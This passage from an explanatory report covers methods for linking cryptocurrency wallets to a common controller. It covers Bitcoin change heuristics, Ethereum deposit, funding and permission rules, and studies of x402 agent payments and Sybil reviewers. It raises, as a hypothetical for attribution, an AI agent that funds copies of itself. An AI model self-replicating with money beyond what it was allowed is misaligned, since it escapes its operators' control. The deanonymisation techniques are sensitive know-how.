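A round amount is a clue that an output is the payment. In the example, the seller receives 30,000,000 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) and the change is 69,998,590. The rule assumes that a person chose a round price and that the software calculated the fee and put the remainder in the change. Since people often think in dollars, Schnoering and colleagues adjust the rounding to the exchange rate. Their unit is the largest power of ten in satoshis worth no more than a dollar, and they count multiples of it as round. At $50,000 per bitcoin, that unit is 1,000 satoshis, or 50 cents. A price set in dollars and converted at the exact rate will usually not be round in satoshis.

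Bitcoin also has several address formats, and a wallet usually keeps to one. If A and C have the same format and P has another, C is probably the change. This clue disappears if the software matches the change address to the payee's format. *How to Peel a Million* (Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues, 2022) describes a proposed update to the main Bitcoin software that does this. The clue can also mislead when a wallet switches to a newer format.

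Other rules compare software features, which are settings that most users never notice:

- the transaction's version number
- a lock time, which sets the earliest point at which the transaction may enter the blockchain
- permission to replace the transaction with one that pays a higher fee
- SegWit, a newer format that stores signatures separately

The analyst looks up the transactions that later spent outputs C and P, and checks which one resembles the original payment. This assumes that the payer kept the same software and settings and that the payee uses different ones. It also requires someone to have spent the money, so it is little help with funds an agent still holds.

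Finally, some programs always list the change first or always list it last. Kappos and colleagues found that 18 of the 60 Bitcoin service wallets they examined did this. Another 30 listed it sometimes first and sometimes last, which doesn't help identify the change when a payment has only two outputs. The position is also useless if the software shuffles its outputs.

### Payments whose change came to light later

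These rules are hard to check because the ledger doesn't record which output was the change. Möser and Narayanan used later transactions to identify it. Suppose an agent spends from addresses A and B together and the change goes to C. A month later, after receiving more money at A, it spends from A and C together. The common-input heuristic now puts C in the same cluster as A and B, which shows that C received the change from the first payment.

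They searched the blockchain up to the end of June 2021 and found 495 million transactions with two outputs, about three quarters of the total. In 53.41 million of these, the change went to an address that was not an input but belonged to the same common-input cluster as the inputs. They then removed the doubtful or uninformative cases. In the largest group removed, 15.17 million transactions, an observer could already have recognised the change address at the time of the payment. Smaller groups had unspent outputs, seemed to return both outputs to the payer, or came from clusters that had probably already merged unrelated owners, such as the Mt. Gox cluster. This left 35.26 million test transactions from 3.6 million clusters.

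The accuracy of this ground truth depends on the accuracy of the common-input heuristic that produced it. It also over-represents wallets that reuse addresses and combine their funds, so an agent that never reused an address would rarely appear in it. In the test set, 38.9% of transactions had three or more inputs, compared with 7.6% of the payments whose change was still unknown.

Möser and Narayanan tested 26 heuristics. Nine used the payment itself, such as its amounts and address types, and 17 compared software features with those of later transactions. Each could choose an output or abstain. A selection of the results:

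| Clue | Chose the change | Chose the payee | Correct when it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round amount, loosest version | 46.7% | 1.2% | 97% |
| Round amount, strictest version | 10.7% | 0.1% | 99% |
| No unnecessary inputs | 30.6% | 2.6% | 92% |
| Address type | 23.7% | 3.1% | 88% |
| Lock time | 30.7% | 0.3% | 99% |
| Version number | 24.5% | 0.4% | 98% |
| Number of outputs | 28.3% | 12.9% | 69% |

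The last column follows from the two before it. Most of the rules are right when they give a result, but they give none for most payments, so no single rule identifies the change in a large share of them. The fresh-address rule was not among the 26, but other counts in the study show how accurate it would have been. In 19.38 million test transactions the change address was fresh and the payee's was not, and in about 0.81 million the reverse was true. The rule would thus have been right in 96% of the cases where it gave a result. This figure overstates the rule's accuracy, since most payments with reused change addresses had already been removed from the set.

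Rules based on the payment itself became less useful over the years, probably because round amounts became rarer, while rules based on software features improved as Bitcoin gained more optional features on which wallets could differ. In late 2017, when many wallets began switching to SegWit, the feature rules made more correct choices but also more wrong ones. The wrong choices increased because a payer who upgraded between two transactions looked like a different user.

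Möser and Narayanan therefore combined the rules. A simple vote that required a lead of seven rules found 37% of the change outputs and mistook fewer than 0.1% of payee outputs for change. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the rules' results and data such as the fee, the date and the number of inputs. At a false positive rate of 0.06%, the forest found 82% of the change outputs, compared with about 39% for the vote. The forest also did well on ransomware payments that other researchers had identified, and slightly less well on payments between labelled services.

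### What the predictions did to the clustering

Even a model this accurate can cause cluster collapse, in which a few false links join many unrelated controllers. Möser and Narayanan ran the model on 310 million payments whose change was unknown and accepted only predictions with a probability above 0.99. This identified change in about half of the payments. Merging each predicted change address with its payer reduced 184.3 million clusters to 39.8 million, but one of these contained 223.9 million addresses. That cluster combined 113 of the 273 clusters for which they had labels, including exchanges and gambling sites.

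The threshold corresponded to a false positive rate of 0.044%. If that rate held outside the test set, 310 million payments would produce about 136,000 false links. Most would do little harm because they would join small clusters, but one false link between two exchanges would merge all their addresses into one cluster.

They addressed this by also using the model to identify outputs that were almost certainly payments to someone else, since the payer and payee should stay in separate clusters. For every output with a change probability below 0.01, they added a constraint that blocked any merge joining the two clusters. The constraints blocked 413,608 merges, and the giant cluster did not form. The Mt. Gox cluster grew by only 10%, to 14.5 million addresses. Two labelled services still merged in seven cases. Loosening the model's false positive rate to 0.1% raised this number to 12, and loosening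 it to 1% raised it to 60, even with the constraints.

In at least 90% of the remaining merges, the smaller cluster had made at most one outgoing transaction. Change heuristics are therefore mainly useful for attaching small clusters that the common-input heuristic leaves separate. An agent's scattered addresses would often form such clusters.

The corrected clustering also changed estimates of how much money moved. The recorded flow from 15 drug markets to exchanges rose by 13.8%, because the clusters now included more of the markets' addresses. The estimate of bitcoin moved per day fell by 11.9%, because some apparent payments were change returned to the sender. The same corrections could raise the estimate of what a known AI agent paid to others and lower the estimate of what all agents spent in total.

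### Following a chain of change

The agent in the example might then pay a bill of 0.1 from its 0.7 at C, sending about 0.6 in change to a new address D, and pay another bill from D. Investigators call such a series a peel chain, because each payment peels a little off the original sum. Investigators who follow the chain to its end find the agent's remaining money and every purchase along the way, even if the agent never spends from two addresses together.

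Kappos and colleagues built a procedure for this. It starts from a cluster formed by the common-input heuristic and records which software features, address types and change positions occur in it. For each transaction it then does the following:

1. It lists the outputs in the positions where this cluster usually puts its change.
2. It discards any that nobody has spent, or whose address type doesn't occur in the cluster.
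3. It discards any that someone later spent in a transaction with features unknown in the cluster.
4. If exactly one output remains, it treats that output as the change and moves on to the transaction that spent it. Otherwise it stops.

Chainalysis supplied the test data. Kappos and colleagues chose 60 sound clusters, each belonging to one service, and 60 mixed clusters containing CoinJoins, the joint transactions for which the common-input heuristic fails. They matched the two groups for size and period. A classifier trained on the features distinguished sound clusters from mixed ones with 89.2% accuracy. The sound clusters were also less fragmented, averaging 14 separate chains per 100 transactions, compared with 43 in the mixed ones.

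They then let their procedure and four earlier rules extend the 60 sound clusters. The false discovery rate is the share of newly added transactions that turned out to be wrong:

| How the rule chose the change | Transactions added per 100 | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| The only fresh address of two outputs | 93 | 64.19% |
| The only fresh address, with no input address among the outputs | 80 | 51.64% |
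| The same, but skipping joint transactions | 74 | 48.7% |
| The only fresh address of two outputs, with an amount that isn't round and other limits | 29 | 12.7% |
| Features and position | 147 | 0.62% |
| Features and position, with an extra condition | 124 | 0.02% |

Fresh-address rules do badly in this test, although a similar rule would have been right 96% of the time on Möser and Narayanan's test set. This may be because the clusters here belonged to services, whose habits may differ, and because Bitcoin had changed since 2013, when the first of these rules appeared. Errors also accumulate along a chain, because after one wrong step the analyst is following somebody else's money and every later transaction is wrong too. With an error rate of 2% per step, about half of all chains contain an error after 34 steps.

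The true error rate is probably higher than 0.02%. Kappos and colleagues counted an added transaction as wrong only if Chainalysis had labelled it as another party's, and counted all unlabelled ones as correct. The extra condition admits a transaction only if its input addresses have never been spent together with any others, which excludes large clusters, the ones most likely to have labels. They also devised the condition after inspecting errors in the same 60 clusters they used to score it. The large advantage over the older rules is still convincing because they scored all the rules the same way.

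They also tried the method on the Sterlingov case, in which investigators had linked a 2011 withdrawal from Mt. Gox to a deposit at Bitcoin Fog. Following the money forwards failed after one step, because both outputs had the same features. Working backwards from the deposit reached the withdrawal in seven steps. But every transaction in 2011 had the same features, so a backward search could have gone on indefinitely without any sign that the money had changed hands. The link was credible mainly because several paths led back to the same withdrawal.

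### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Simulations are another source of ground truth, since the owner of each address is known. Gong, Chow and Yiu (2025), in *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method*, simulated 50 to 100 users who made between 5,000 and 20,000 transactions. The common-input heuristic combined with a fresh-address rule had an average error rate of 64.68%. Adding two stricter change rules, one of them based on address type, improved the result by about 14%. These figures depend heavily on how the simulated users behave. The simulator draws version numbers and similar settings at random from Bitcoin-wide frequencies, so its wallets lack the consistent patterns that the best-performing rules rely on.

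The paper's survey of the real blockchain, which ends in 2023, better shows how the clues are shifting. Up to February 2023, 36% of transactions used SegWit, and from March to December, 93% did. The chance that two random transactions agreed on SegWit therefore rose from 54% to 87%, so a match became weaker evidence. The share of transactions that the sender could replace rose from 9% to 58%, which made that feature more useful because the chance of an accidental match fell from 83% to 51%. A model trained on data up to 2021, like Möser and Narayanan's, would have outdated weights for both features.

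*Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* rebuilds Möser and Narayanan's model. On held-out transactions from their own data, the rebuilt model chose the right output 99.43% of the time. The researchers then combined it with the common-input heuristic to decide whether pairs of independently labelled addresses belonged to the same organisation. The combination's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on pairs that belong together and pairs that don't) was 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A set of simpler heuristics scored 59.2%, and the paper's own method, which uses a neural network to split doubtful clusters, scored 67.6%.

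The two figures for the rebuilt model measure different things. The first is how accurately the model chose between two outputs, on payments whose change later became visible. The second also includes the common-input heuristic's mistakes, and it comes from small excerpts of the blockchain, which may lack some of the transactions that connect two addresses. The researchers also describe merging on the 0.99 threshold without mentioning the constraints that prevented collapse. The second figure therefore doesn't show that the change predictions themselves were poor, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model with 99% accuracy on payments will produce clusters that are equally accurate.

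### Agents built on the same library

Nobody has tested change heuristics on AI agents' wallets, so any estimate of how well they would work there is an inference. If an agent's software returns change to the address it spent from, the ledger shows the link directly.

An agent that uses fresh change addresses should be fairly easy to follow when it pays a business that uses different software, because the same library builds all the agent's transactions and no person changes the settings between payments. Kappos and colleagues observed something similar in large services, whose payment scripts create long chains with regular patterns. Round amounts would probably be a weak clue, since software often calculates the price an agent pays.

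Linking a payment to its change becomes difficult when agents pay one another. In the Kappos test, 26 of the 120 clusters had identical features, which matched the default settings of the standard wallet software. Two clusters picked at random would both come from that group about 5% of the time, but two agents built on the same library with its default settings would match nearly every time. Kappos and colleagues warn that their rules would stop working if everyone had the same features, and a population of agents on one library comes close to that.

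If the data seller in the first example is such an agent, P and C are probably both fresh, of the same type, and later spent in transactions with the same features. A cautious rule would identify neither as change. But if the buyer leaves its 0.7 at C while the seller immediately spends its 0.3, the Kappos procedure discards C because it is unspent. That leaves only P, the seller's output, unless its position rules it out. The procedure would then merge the two agents into one cluster and follow the seller's money as if it were the buyer's.

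Output position may be the best remaining clue here. Many agent libraries are open source, so an analyst could look up where the library places the change. *An Analysis of Anonymity in the Bitcoin System* suggested a similar approach in 2011. This would work even between identical agents, as long as the library doesn't shuffle its outputs and the operator hasn't altered it. Shared features should not count as evidence that the same operator controls two agents, because many unrelated operators may have installed the same library.

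Change heuristics can also fail when an agent funds a copy of itself. Suppose an agent with 1.0 coin sends half to a new copy and the other half returns to the original. If the operator holds both keys, both outputs belong in one cluster, but a change heuristic is designed to find one payment and one change output. At best it would link one half to the original and record the other as spending. Möser and Narayanan removed payments of this kind from their test set wherever they could recognise them, so their accuracy figures don't cover a population of agents that moves money among its own members.

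## Linking wallets by funding, deposits and permissions

The agent payments that researchers have measured on a large scale ran on Base and Solana, which keep account balances, so the two Bitcoin rules cannot link wallets there. Instead, analysts look at where a wallet's money first came from, where it ends up, and who else may spend it.

These traces are weaker evidence than co-spending, which requires a signature for every address. A transfer from a treasury to a new wallet has just the treasury's signature, and the sender needs to know only the new wallet's address.

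*Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies* (Stütz, Stifter and colleagues, 2026) points to three substitute heuristics that Friedhelm Victor proposed for Ethereum in 2020, based on exchange deposits, token giveaways and spending permissions. Together, they grouped 17.9% of the ordinary accounts active in Ethereum's first four years into more than 340,000 clusters. The deposit heuristic was the most effective. Most of the accounts studied belonged to people and businesses, so the percentage may not hold for agents.

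### Exchange deposit addresses

A customer who wants to sell cryptocurrency at an exchange usually gets a personal deposit address there. The exchange holds the key, and its software forwards whatever arrives to the exchange's main wallet. Suppose an operator runs three agents with wallets W1, W2 and W3, and cashes out their earnings through one deposit address, D. The rule finds the connection as follows:

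1. The analyst starts with a list of exchanges' main wallets.
2. A program looks for addresses that receive a sum and soon pass on nearly all of it to one of those wallets. Victor's settings allow a difference of 0.01 ether and a delay of 3,200 blocks, or roughly eleven hours.
3. The program treats these as deposit addresses, after removing known services such as other exchanges.
4. It joins the wallets that sent money to the same deposit address. D itself stays out of the cluster because the exchange controls it.

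Links can form chains, as they do under the common-input heuristic. If W3 and a fourth wallet both pay into a deposit address at a second exchange, all four wallets fall into the same cluster.

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023), a study of who runs Ethereum's network, applied the deposit rule and grouped 6,788,215 addresses into 1,410,523 clusters, an average of 4.8 each. The clustered addresses made up 2.93% of all Ethereum addresses in May 2023. Most addresses were left unclustered in Victor's study too, but this percentage is much lower than Victor's, partly because it counts every address, while Victor counted only active accounts.

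The rule depends on only one exchange customer using the deposit address. An operator might publish D as the address where customers pay the agent, so that its revenue goes directly to the exchange. The rule could then link the agent's customers to one another, even though they only share a supplier.

Other shared recipients can mislead in the same way. Xiong and colleagues looked up 669 payments that reviewers of agents on Base had cited as proof of purchase. All but one had gone to a single escrow contract, which holds a buyer's money until the seller has done the work. An analyst who mistook that contract for someone's private deposit address would merge the unrelated buyers behind those payments into one cluster.

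For agents, the deposit rule is also more likely to reveal operators than independent software, because exchanges normally want an identified customer. An agent that earns USDC and spends it on servers also doesn't need to cash out.

### Giveaways and permissions

New cryptocurrency projects often give free tokens to addresses that meet some condition, such as having used the project's software. In these giveaways, called airdrops, someone with 100 eligible addresses receives 100 shares and then usually gathers them at one address to sell. Victor's second rule groups recipients that send their tokens on to the same address. The analyst must exclude exchange addresses, because thousands of unrelated recipients send tokens there to sell.

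A thief can leave the same pattern as an owner. Bitquery, a blockchain data firm, investigated the draining of wallets created by a Telegram bot called LootBot, which collects airdrops for its customers and keeps the keys to their wallets. If a thief with those keys moves many customers' tokens to one address, the rule will treat the transfers as one owner consolidating funds. As with Mt. Gox's sweeps, the resulting cluster would be inaccurate for the wallets' earlier history.

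Most token contracts let an owner authorise another address to spend up to a set amount of the owner's tokens. The third rule assumes that if address A authorises address B, and B is an ordinary account, one party controls both, since few people would let a stranger spend their money. The rule excludes permissions given to smart contracts, because many unrelated people use the same trading contracts.

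Operators have a good reason to break the assumption that one party controls both addresses in a spending permission, because a permission lets them limit what an agent can spend. Suppose an operator keeps 5,000 USDC at address A and authorises an agent's wallet, B, to spend 50 of it. If the operator also has B's key, merging the addresses is correct. If only the agent has it, A and B have different controllers, and an analyst who labels the merged cluster "AI agent" attributes to the agent a hundred times what it can spend. The permission also needs only A's signature, so anyone can authorise an agent's address to spend a few worthless tokens, and a program that treats every permission as a sign of common control would merge the two addresses.

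The signature in an x402 payment is not a permission of this kind and is no reason to join payer and relayer.

### One key on several blockchains

Bitcoin clustering rules can sometimes help link Ethereum accounts too. The two chains write addresses differently, but both can derive them from the same kind of public key. When the holder of a key spends, the public key becomes visible or can be recovered from the signature, and anyone can compute the matching address on the other chain. If a Bitcoin transaction spends from two addresses together, and both keys also have Ethereum accounts, the common-input link also applies to those accounts.

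Stütz and colleagues compared six cryptocurrencies and found 1,604,614 keys in use on at least two of them, including 497,178 on both Bitcoin and Ethereum. They separately identified the 1,429,008 keys that had signed transactions on more than one chain, because signing requires the secret key, whereas anyone can send money to a key's address on another chain without the owner's involvement. Signatures from the same key on two chains may still come from different people, since keys can leak.

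One key gives an ordinary account the same address on Ethereum and Base, so an analyst can follow an agent between the two networks by matching addresses. Linking wallets by a shared key is harder between Bitcoin and Base, because it works only if the agent's software reuses the key, and wallet programs that generate keys from a seed normally derive separate ones for different coins.

### The first funder

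First-funder clustering uses the transfer that first put money into a wallet:

1. For each wallet, the program finds the earliest incoming transfer and records the sender.
2. If the sender is an exchange or another public service, the program makes no link.
3. Otherwise, it joins the wallets that the same sender was the first to fund. Some versions include the sender in the cluster.

In step 1 the program has to follow USDC as well as ether, or it would find no funder for many wallets that only make x402 payments.

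If two wallets received their first funds from the same address, whoever could spend from that address funded both wallets but may not be able to take the money back. Each transfer might be a grant, a wage, a gift, or a customer's withdrawal of their own funds.

The rule's accuracy depends mostly on who the funder is. Suppose an address has funded 300 wallets, which the rule links into 44,850 pairs. If one operator controls all the wallets, every pair is correct. If the funder serves 100 customers with three wallets each, only 300 pairs are correct, and the pairwise precision is 0.7%. Precision would be far lower for an exchange with a million customers. Step 2 therefore requires most of the skill in first-funder clustering.

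### Operators behind the x402 payments

In the largest application of this method to agents' payments, Ling and colleagues examined 136,708,672 x402 payments on Base over 280 days, from September 2025 to June 2026. The payments came from 491,587 wallets, went to 116,781 recipients and were worth $44.1 million.

Two rules linked the wallets. The first grouped wallets that had exactly the same funder, which had often sent each wallet the same amount. The second grouped batches of addresses that shared an unlikely ending. Addresses look random, but software can generate keys until one produces an address that ends in chosen characters, and some operators mark their wallets this way.

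The larger a batch of addresses with the same ending, the less likely the match is accidental. Suppose the rule compares the last six characters, each of which can take 16 values. There are about 16.8 million possible endings, yet among 491,587 random addresses about 7,200 pairs would match by accident because there are so many pairs to compare. Twenty addresses with one ending would be very unlikely to occur by accident, since the expected number with any particular ending is only 0.03. Even a convincing batch shows only that the same party probably generated the addresses, and that party could be a platform that made them for its customers.

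To prevent false merges, Ling and colleagues accepted a funder as a link between wallets only if nearly all the wallets it funded belonged to one operator's group and paid into that operator's main receiving address, or hub. They did not link wallets through exchanges, relayers, bridges (which move money between blockchains), routers (which pass payments on) or contracts that create wallets.

Because the rule ignores exchanges, it did not merge a group of three wallets first funded from Binance and Gate with those exchanges' other customers. However, it also fails to link wallets that a single operator funds directly from an exchange. *Is This a Loophole in the Law?*, by the analytics firm Bubblemaps, describes 100 airdrop recipients that all received similar sums through the exchange OKX at about the same minute and later claimed tokens worth $170 million. A rule that ignored exchanges would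 leave them as 100 separate clusters, and the case for a single owner would rest on the amounts and the timing.

Clustering made the x402 economy look much more concentrated. The 112 most active wallets were needed to account for more than half of all payments, but grouping wallets by operator reduced that number to three operators: lnpay with 23.08%, t54 with 21.74%, and a self-payment campaign from November 2025 with 20.13%.

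The campaign fits slightly awkwardly in that list because it consists almost entirely of the three exchange-funded wallets that the funding rule did not link. They stopped within two seconds of one another, which is good evidence of coordination, but it comes from timing rather than funding. The count of three doesn't depend on grouping these wallets. Together they made 19.8% of all payments, so at least one made 6.6% or more, and adding that wallet to lnpay and t54 gives over 51%.

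### Following the money out of the cluster

Ling and colleagues recognised that a shared funder could not tell them whether payments were real purchases. Companies that run wallets for customers' agents often fill them all from one treasury, and someone faking demand would do the same. They therefore asked whether the money eventually reached anyone outside the cluster, and sorted the payments into three tiers:

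| Tier | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | a wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | payer and recipient are in one linked cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | the recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | 29.09% |

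Self-payments make up nearly all of the fictitious tier. The rest comes from four closed clusters whose hubs moved $779,489, none of it to outsiders.

The lnpay case shows how strict the standard for the fictitious tier is. A funder put in 10,000 USDC and started 337 wallets with 40 or 50 USDC each. Even at 40 USDC each, that comes to 13,480 USDC, so some of the money must have gone around more than once. The wallets then made 31,551,433 payments to lnpay's hub and none to an outside seller. The hub took in $415,765 and returned $408,848, or 98.34%, to the original funder. Because the remaining $6,917 left the loop, these payments count as internal, not fictitious.

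The clustering attributes most payments but few wallets. The unattributed tier contains 457,400 payers, about 93% of all paying wallets, but only 15% of the payments. An analyst estimating how many separate agents hold money would still have to account for those wallets.

Ling and colleagues studied this tail with a model trained on 438 payers that seven people had labelled by behaviour. It classed 87.82% of the payers as resembling manufactured activity. They left this figure out of their main results because real agents also make tiny, regular automatic payments, and the model may have learned stereotypes held by the people who labelled the examples.

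Their estimate of independent activity ranges from $187,861 to $20.26 million. The lower figure counts only the unattributed money that reached a service listed in the main public catalogue of x402 sellers, while the upper figure counts everything outside the fictitious tier.

Three gaps in the evidence keep the range this wide. About $12.6 million of unattributed money went to recipients outside the catalogue, which could be private services or somebody's other wallets. A further $7.4 million stayed within linked clusters, but a platform's internal transfers might correspond to real customer orders. The ledger also doesn't record whether anyone delivered data or computing time in return for the money, so better clustering would not settle either point.

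The third gap is that the lower figure, $187,861, could still include some money that operators paid themselves. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that finding no link between a buyer and a listed seller doesn't prove they are unrelated. For example, a seller who funded its own buyers through an exchange would appear independent of them. The figure is the best-supported amount, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum.

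On Solana, where the available data allowed only a rougher analysis, one funder had started 56.59% of the 227,133 paying wallets. Most payers there sent at least 90% of their payments to one recipient. This pattern closely resembles the clusters on Base, but it doesn't show whether the funder owned the wallets or was supplying them to others.

### How much rests on shared funding

The fictitious and internal tiers make up 84.98% of payments. Ling and colleagues tested how far this share would fall if a shared funder were not enough evidence to classify a cluster's payments as internal. They looked for a second, independent sign, such as money returning to the funder or many wallets starting on the same day. Clusters without one accounted for at most 12.60% of payments. Reclassifying all of them as possibly independent lowers the total to 72.38%, so the paper gives a range of 72.38 to 84.98%.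 Removing lnpay from the original 84.98% instead leaves 61.90%.

The second signs vary in strength. Lnpay got back nearly all its money, which is hard to explain as ordinary trade. The cluster around t54 made 21.61% of payments, and its signs are that 70.33% of its payers first paid on the same day and that its hub advertises under its own domain. Both could also be true of a platform that launched with a batch of customers' wallets. If that cluster is also counted as ordinary trade, the lower end of the range falls from 72% to about 51%.

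The range concerns only payments that stay within funding-linked clusters, and Ling and colleagues say explicitly that such a cluster need not have one controller. Their summary makes a stronger claim, describing the 84.98% as "operators settling among their own addresses". Estimates of how much each controller holds should follow the paper's definition of a cluster rather than this description.

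### Reviewers with the same funder

Xiong and colleagues applied first-funder clustering to the clients who leave feedback on agents in the ERC-8004 registry. The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can fund a new wallet and review from there. Posing as several parties in this way is called a Sybil attack.

They recorded who first sent each reviewer the currency needed for fees and traced these links back to a common root. If A funded reviewer B and B funded reviewer C, then B and C belong to the same group. The groups could also span blockchains, since they treated the same address on two chains as one funder. Any reviewer who shared a root with another counted as suspicious:

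| Blockchain | Reviewers | Share flagged | Flagged reviewers' share of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% |

Removing the flagged feedback left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no feedback at all.

These shares may be too high. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but mention no exclusion for exchanges, which usually send withdrawals from ordinary accounts. Two strangers who both bought ether at Coinbase could therefore share a funder, and buying there would be an easy way to start on Base, Coinbase's own network. It is unclear how many of the flagged reviewers are strangers like this, so the 90.6% is best read as the share with a funding link to another reviewer.

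In the largest groups, the wallets' behaviour is much stronger evidence of common control than shared funding alone. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of the chain's total. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 80 wallets that had received their first money through a contract, and traced the funding transactions to one operator. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then never made another transaction, a pattern very unlikely among unrelated exchange customers.

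Xiong and colleagues would have missed the group in the Base case if they had excluded every wallet funded by a contract. They instead checked who had triggered the contract, which worked for 155 of the 157 reviewers funded this way.

### One treasury and 300 wallets

Suppose a treasury sends 50 USDC to each of 300 new wallets, and the wallets start paying for data and computing. They could belong to one operator, to 300 customers of a platform, or to copies of an AI agent that the original agent funded. The transfers look identical in all three cases, but the correct clusters differ.

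| Reading | Who controls the wallets | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| One operator's fleet | the operator | wallets pay mainly the operator's own hub, and the money returns to the treasury |
| A platform with 300 customers | the platform if it can sign alone, otherwise the customers | separate customer deposits precede matching top-ups, and withdrawals go to unrelated addresses |
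| An agent and its copies | each copy if it alone has its key, otherwise whoever else does | logs show a new copy starting as each wallet receives money, and some copies fund further wallets |

If the customers or the copies hold their own keys, grouping the 300 wallets into one cluster creates 44,850 false pairs. If the platform holds the keys, the single cluster is correct, but it does not represent a single agent.

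Money flowing back to the treasury is probably the best evidence on the ledger for a fleet. Ling and colleagues point out that an x402 facilitator never returns a seller's receipts to the buyer's funder, so someone has to make that transfer deliberately. It isn't conclusive, because a company might provide wallets to customers' agents, also sell them services, and use the revenue to refill the wallets. If the customers pay the company by card, those payments don't appear on the blockchain.

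Lnpay shows how hard it can be to tell the two readings apart. Ling and colleagues cite its product page, which presents a payment gateway, as documentation that funding many agents' wallets from one treasury is normal and legitimate. They also found that Lnpay's wallets received $1.26 million in x402 payments, only $314 of it from outside the group. The ledger therefore shows little sign of outside customers, though some may have ordered and paid elsewhere.

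Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with Nookplot, a platform that registers agents, had received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. Grouping the identities only by who registered them would attribute them all to one owner. The transfers suggest that the account was a distributor, although one person could still hold many of the receiving addresses.

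The third reading is the hardest to establish. Neither Ling and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues identify any of their clusters as an agent that funded copies of itself. Their methods would not have detected one, because an agent that paid for 80 copies would appear in their data as an operator with 80 wallets.

The pattern of funding could provide a hint, because an operator or platform would normally fund all the wallets from a treasury, while copies that make further copies would produce a family tree. Suppose an agent funds three copies, each of those funds three more, and each of these does the same, making 39 copies in total. Joining only wallets with the same first funder gives 13 separate groups of three. Tracing every wallet to the root, as Xiong and colleagues did, puts all 39 in one group. That single group is correct if the analyst wants the agent population, but not if the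 analyst wants controllers and each copy has sole control of its money.

But a script can produce the same tree, and an agent can fund all its copies directly. To tell whether an agent funded its own copies, an investigator would need evidence from outside the blockchain: the hosting company's records of who started each copy, the agent's logs showing what prompted the transfer, and evidence of who had access to the keys. A platform's customer records could instead rule this out. Requesting a signed message from each wallet would not help much, since a signature proves only that somebody has the key.

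## Linking wallets by when and how they transact

If an operator funds forty agents through an exchange and never pools their money, an analyst can't link the wallets through joint transactions, a common deposit address or their funder. The ledger still shows when each wallet paid and how much. If all forty pay every ten minutes in the same few amounts and stop on the same night, the analyst has some reason to suspect a single operator.

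### Turning a history into a profile

Analysts describe a wallet's behaviour with features that they can compute from its transactions:

- the hours of the day at which it is active
- the gaps between one transaction and the next
- the times of its first and last transactions
- the fees its sender chose
- the amounts, especially round or repeated ones

Fees and amounts are weak signals for linking wallets that make x402 payments. The fee reflects the relayer's software, not the agent's. Amounts repeat because sellers charge fixed prices, so an agent that buys data at a tenth of a cent pays that amount every time. On Solana, Ling and colleagues found that five amounts made up 92.94% of x402 payments.

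A profile is a list of such features as numbers, and two profiles are similar if their numbers are close. Suppose an analyst divides the day into four six-hour periods and records what share of each wallet's payments falls in each:

| Wallet | 0:00–6:00 | 6:00–12:00 | 12:00–18:00 | 18:00–24:00 | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | |
| B | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0.14 |
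| C | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.62 |

The shares for A and B differ by 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the Euclidean distance between them is the square root of the summed squares, or about 0.14. B is therefore a better candidate than C for sharing A's controller, although B may belong to a stranger in the same time zone.

### Matching two addresses of one person

*Blockchain is Watching You* (Béres, Seres and colleagues, 2020) tested profiles of this kind on Ethereum. Its ground truth came from the Ethereum Name Service, which lets people attach a readable name such as alice.eth to an address. The researchers collected names that people had displayed on Twitter and used the 129 names with exactly two addresses as known pairs. For each address in a pair, they ranked the other 3,320 collected addresses by distance and recorded how high its true partner ranked.

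The study compared three kinds of profile. The first used the time of day of each address's transactions. The second used the gas price, the fee per unit of computation, divided by that day's network average so that busy days didn't distort it. The third used the graph of who had transacted with whom. Software turned each address's position in the graph into 128 numbers, giving similar numbers to addresses with similar surroundings.

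Time of day, fees and the transaction graph all linked addresses better than random guessing. Time of day did better than fees, and it worked best when the day was split into only four to six periods, probably because many addresses had too few transactions to fill 24 hourly ones. The graph did best, and its two strongest methods placed the true partner among the 100 nearest addresses almost 20% more often than time or fees did. Combining those two methods gave 1.6 bits of information about an address's owner, equivalent to narrowing 3,320 candidates to about 1,100.

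Even this modest result may not carry over to AI agents. Béres and colleagues chose addresses that seemed to belong to ordinary users rather than bots, and sleep accounts for much of the shape of a person's time profile. Fees were a weak clue because wallet software usually sets them, and agents' software presumably does too.

A rare value can be much more informative than a whole profile. Béres and colleagues also studied Tornado Cash, a mixer where users deposit equal sums into a smart contract and later withdraw them to fresh addresses without revealing which deposit was theirs. One deposit had a gas price of 5.130909091 gwei (billionths of an ether), and a withdrawal 140 blocks later had the same price. Most wallets set whole numbers of gwei, so the match is unlikely to be an accident. Such unusual gas prices linked 80 of the 1,272 withdrawals from the smallest mixer to deposits.

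The time between deposit and withdrawal also helped link them. Most users whose deposits the researchers could link had withdrawn within a day. Assuming that everyone did so cut the average number of candidate deposits from 400 to about 12, but it excludes the true deposit if the user waited longer. This weakness comes from how people use the system. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026), a study of the newer privacy system Railgun, likewise attributes the losses of anonymity it found to users' behaviour rather than the cryptography.

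### Measuring the daily rhythm

Clock times need some care, because the ordinary average of 23:00 and 1:00 is noon. Ling and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure they call hour-of-day amplitude. It treats the day as a circle:

1. Convert the hour h of each payment to an angle, θ = 360° × h/24, so that 6:00 becomes 90° and noon 180°.
2. Treat each payment as an arrow of length 1 pointing in that direction.
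3. Average the arrows, by averaging the cosines and the sines separately.
4. Take twice the length of the average arrow: A = 2 × √(mean cosine² + mean sine²).

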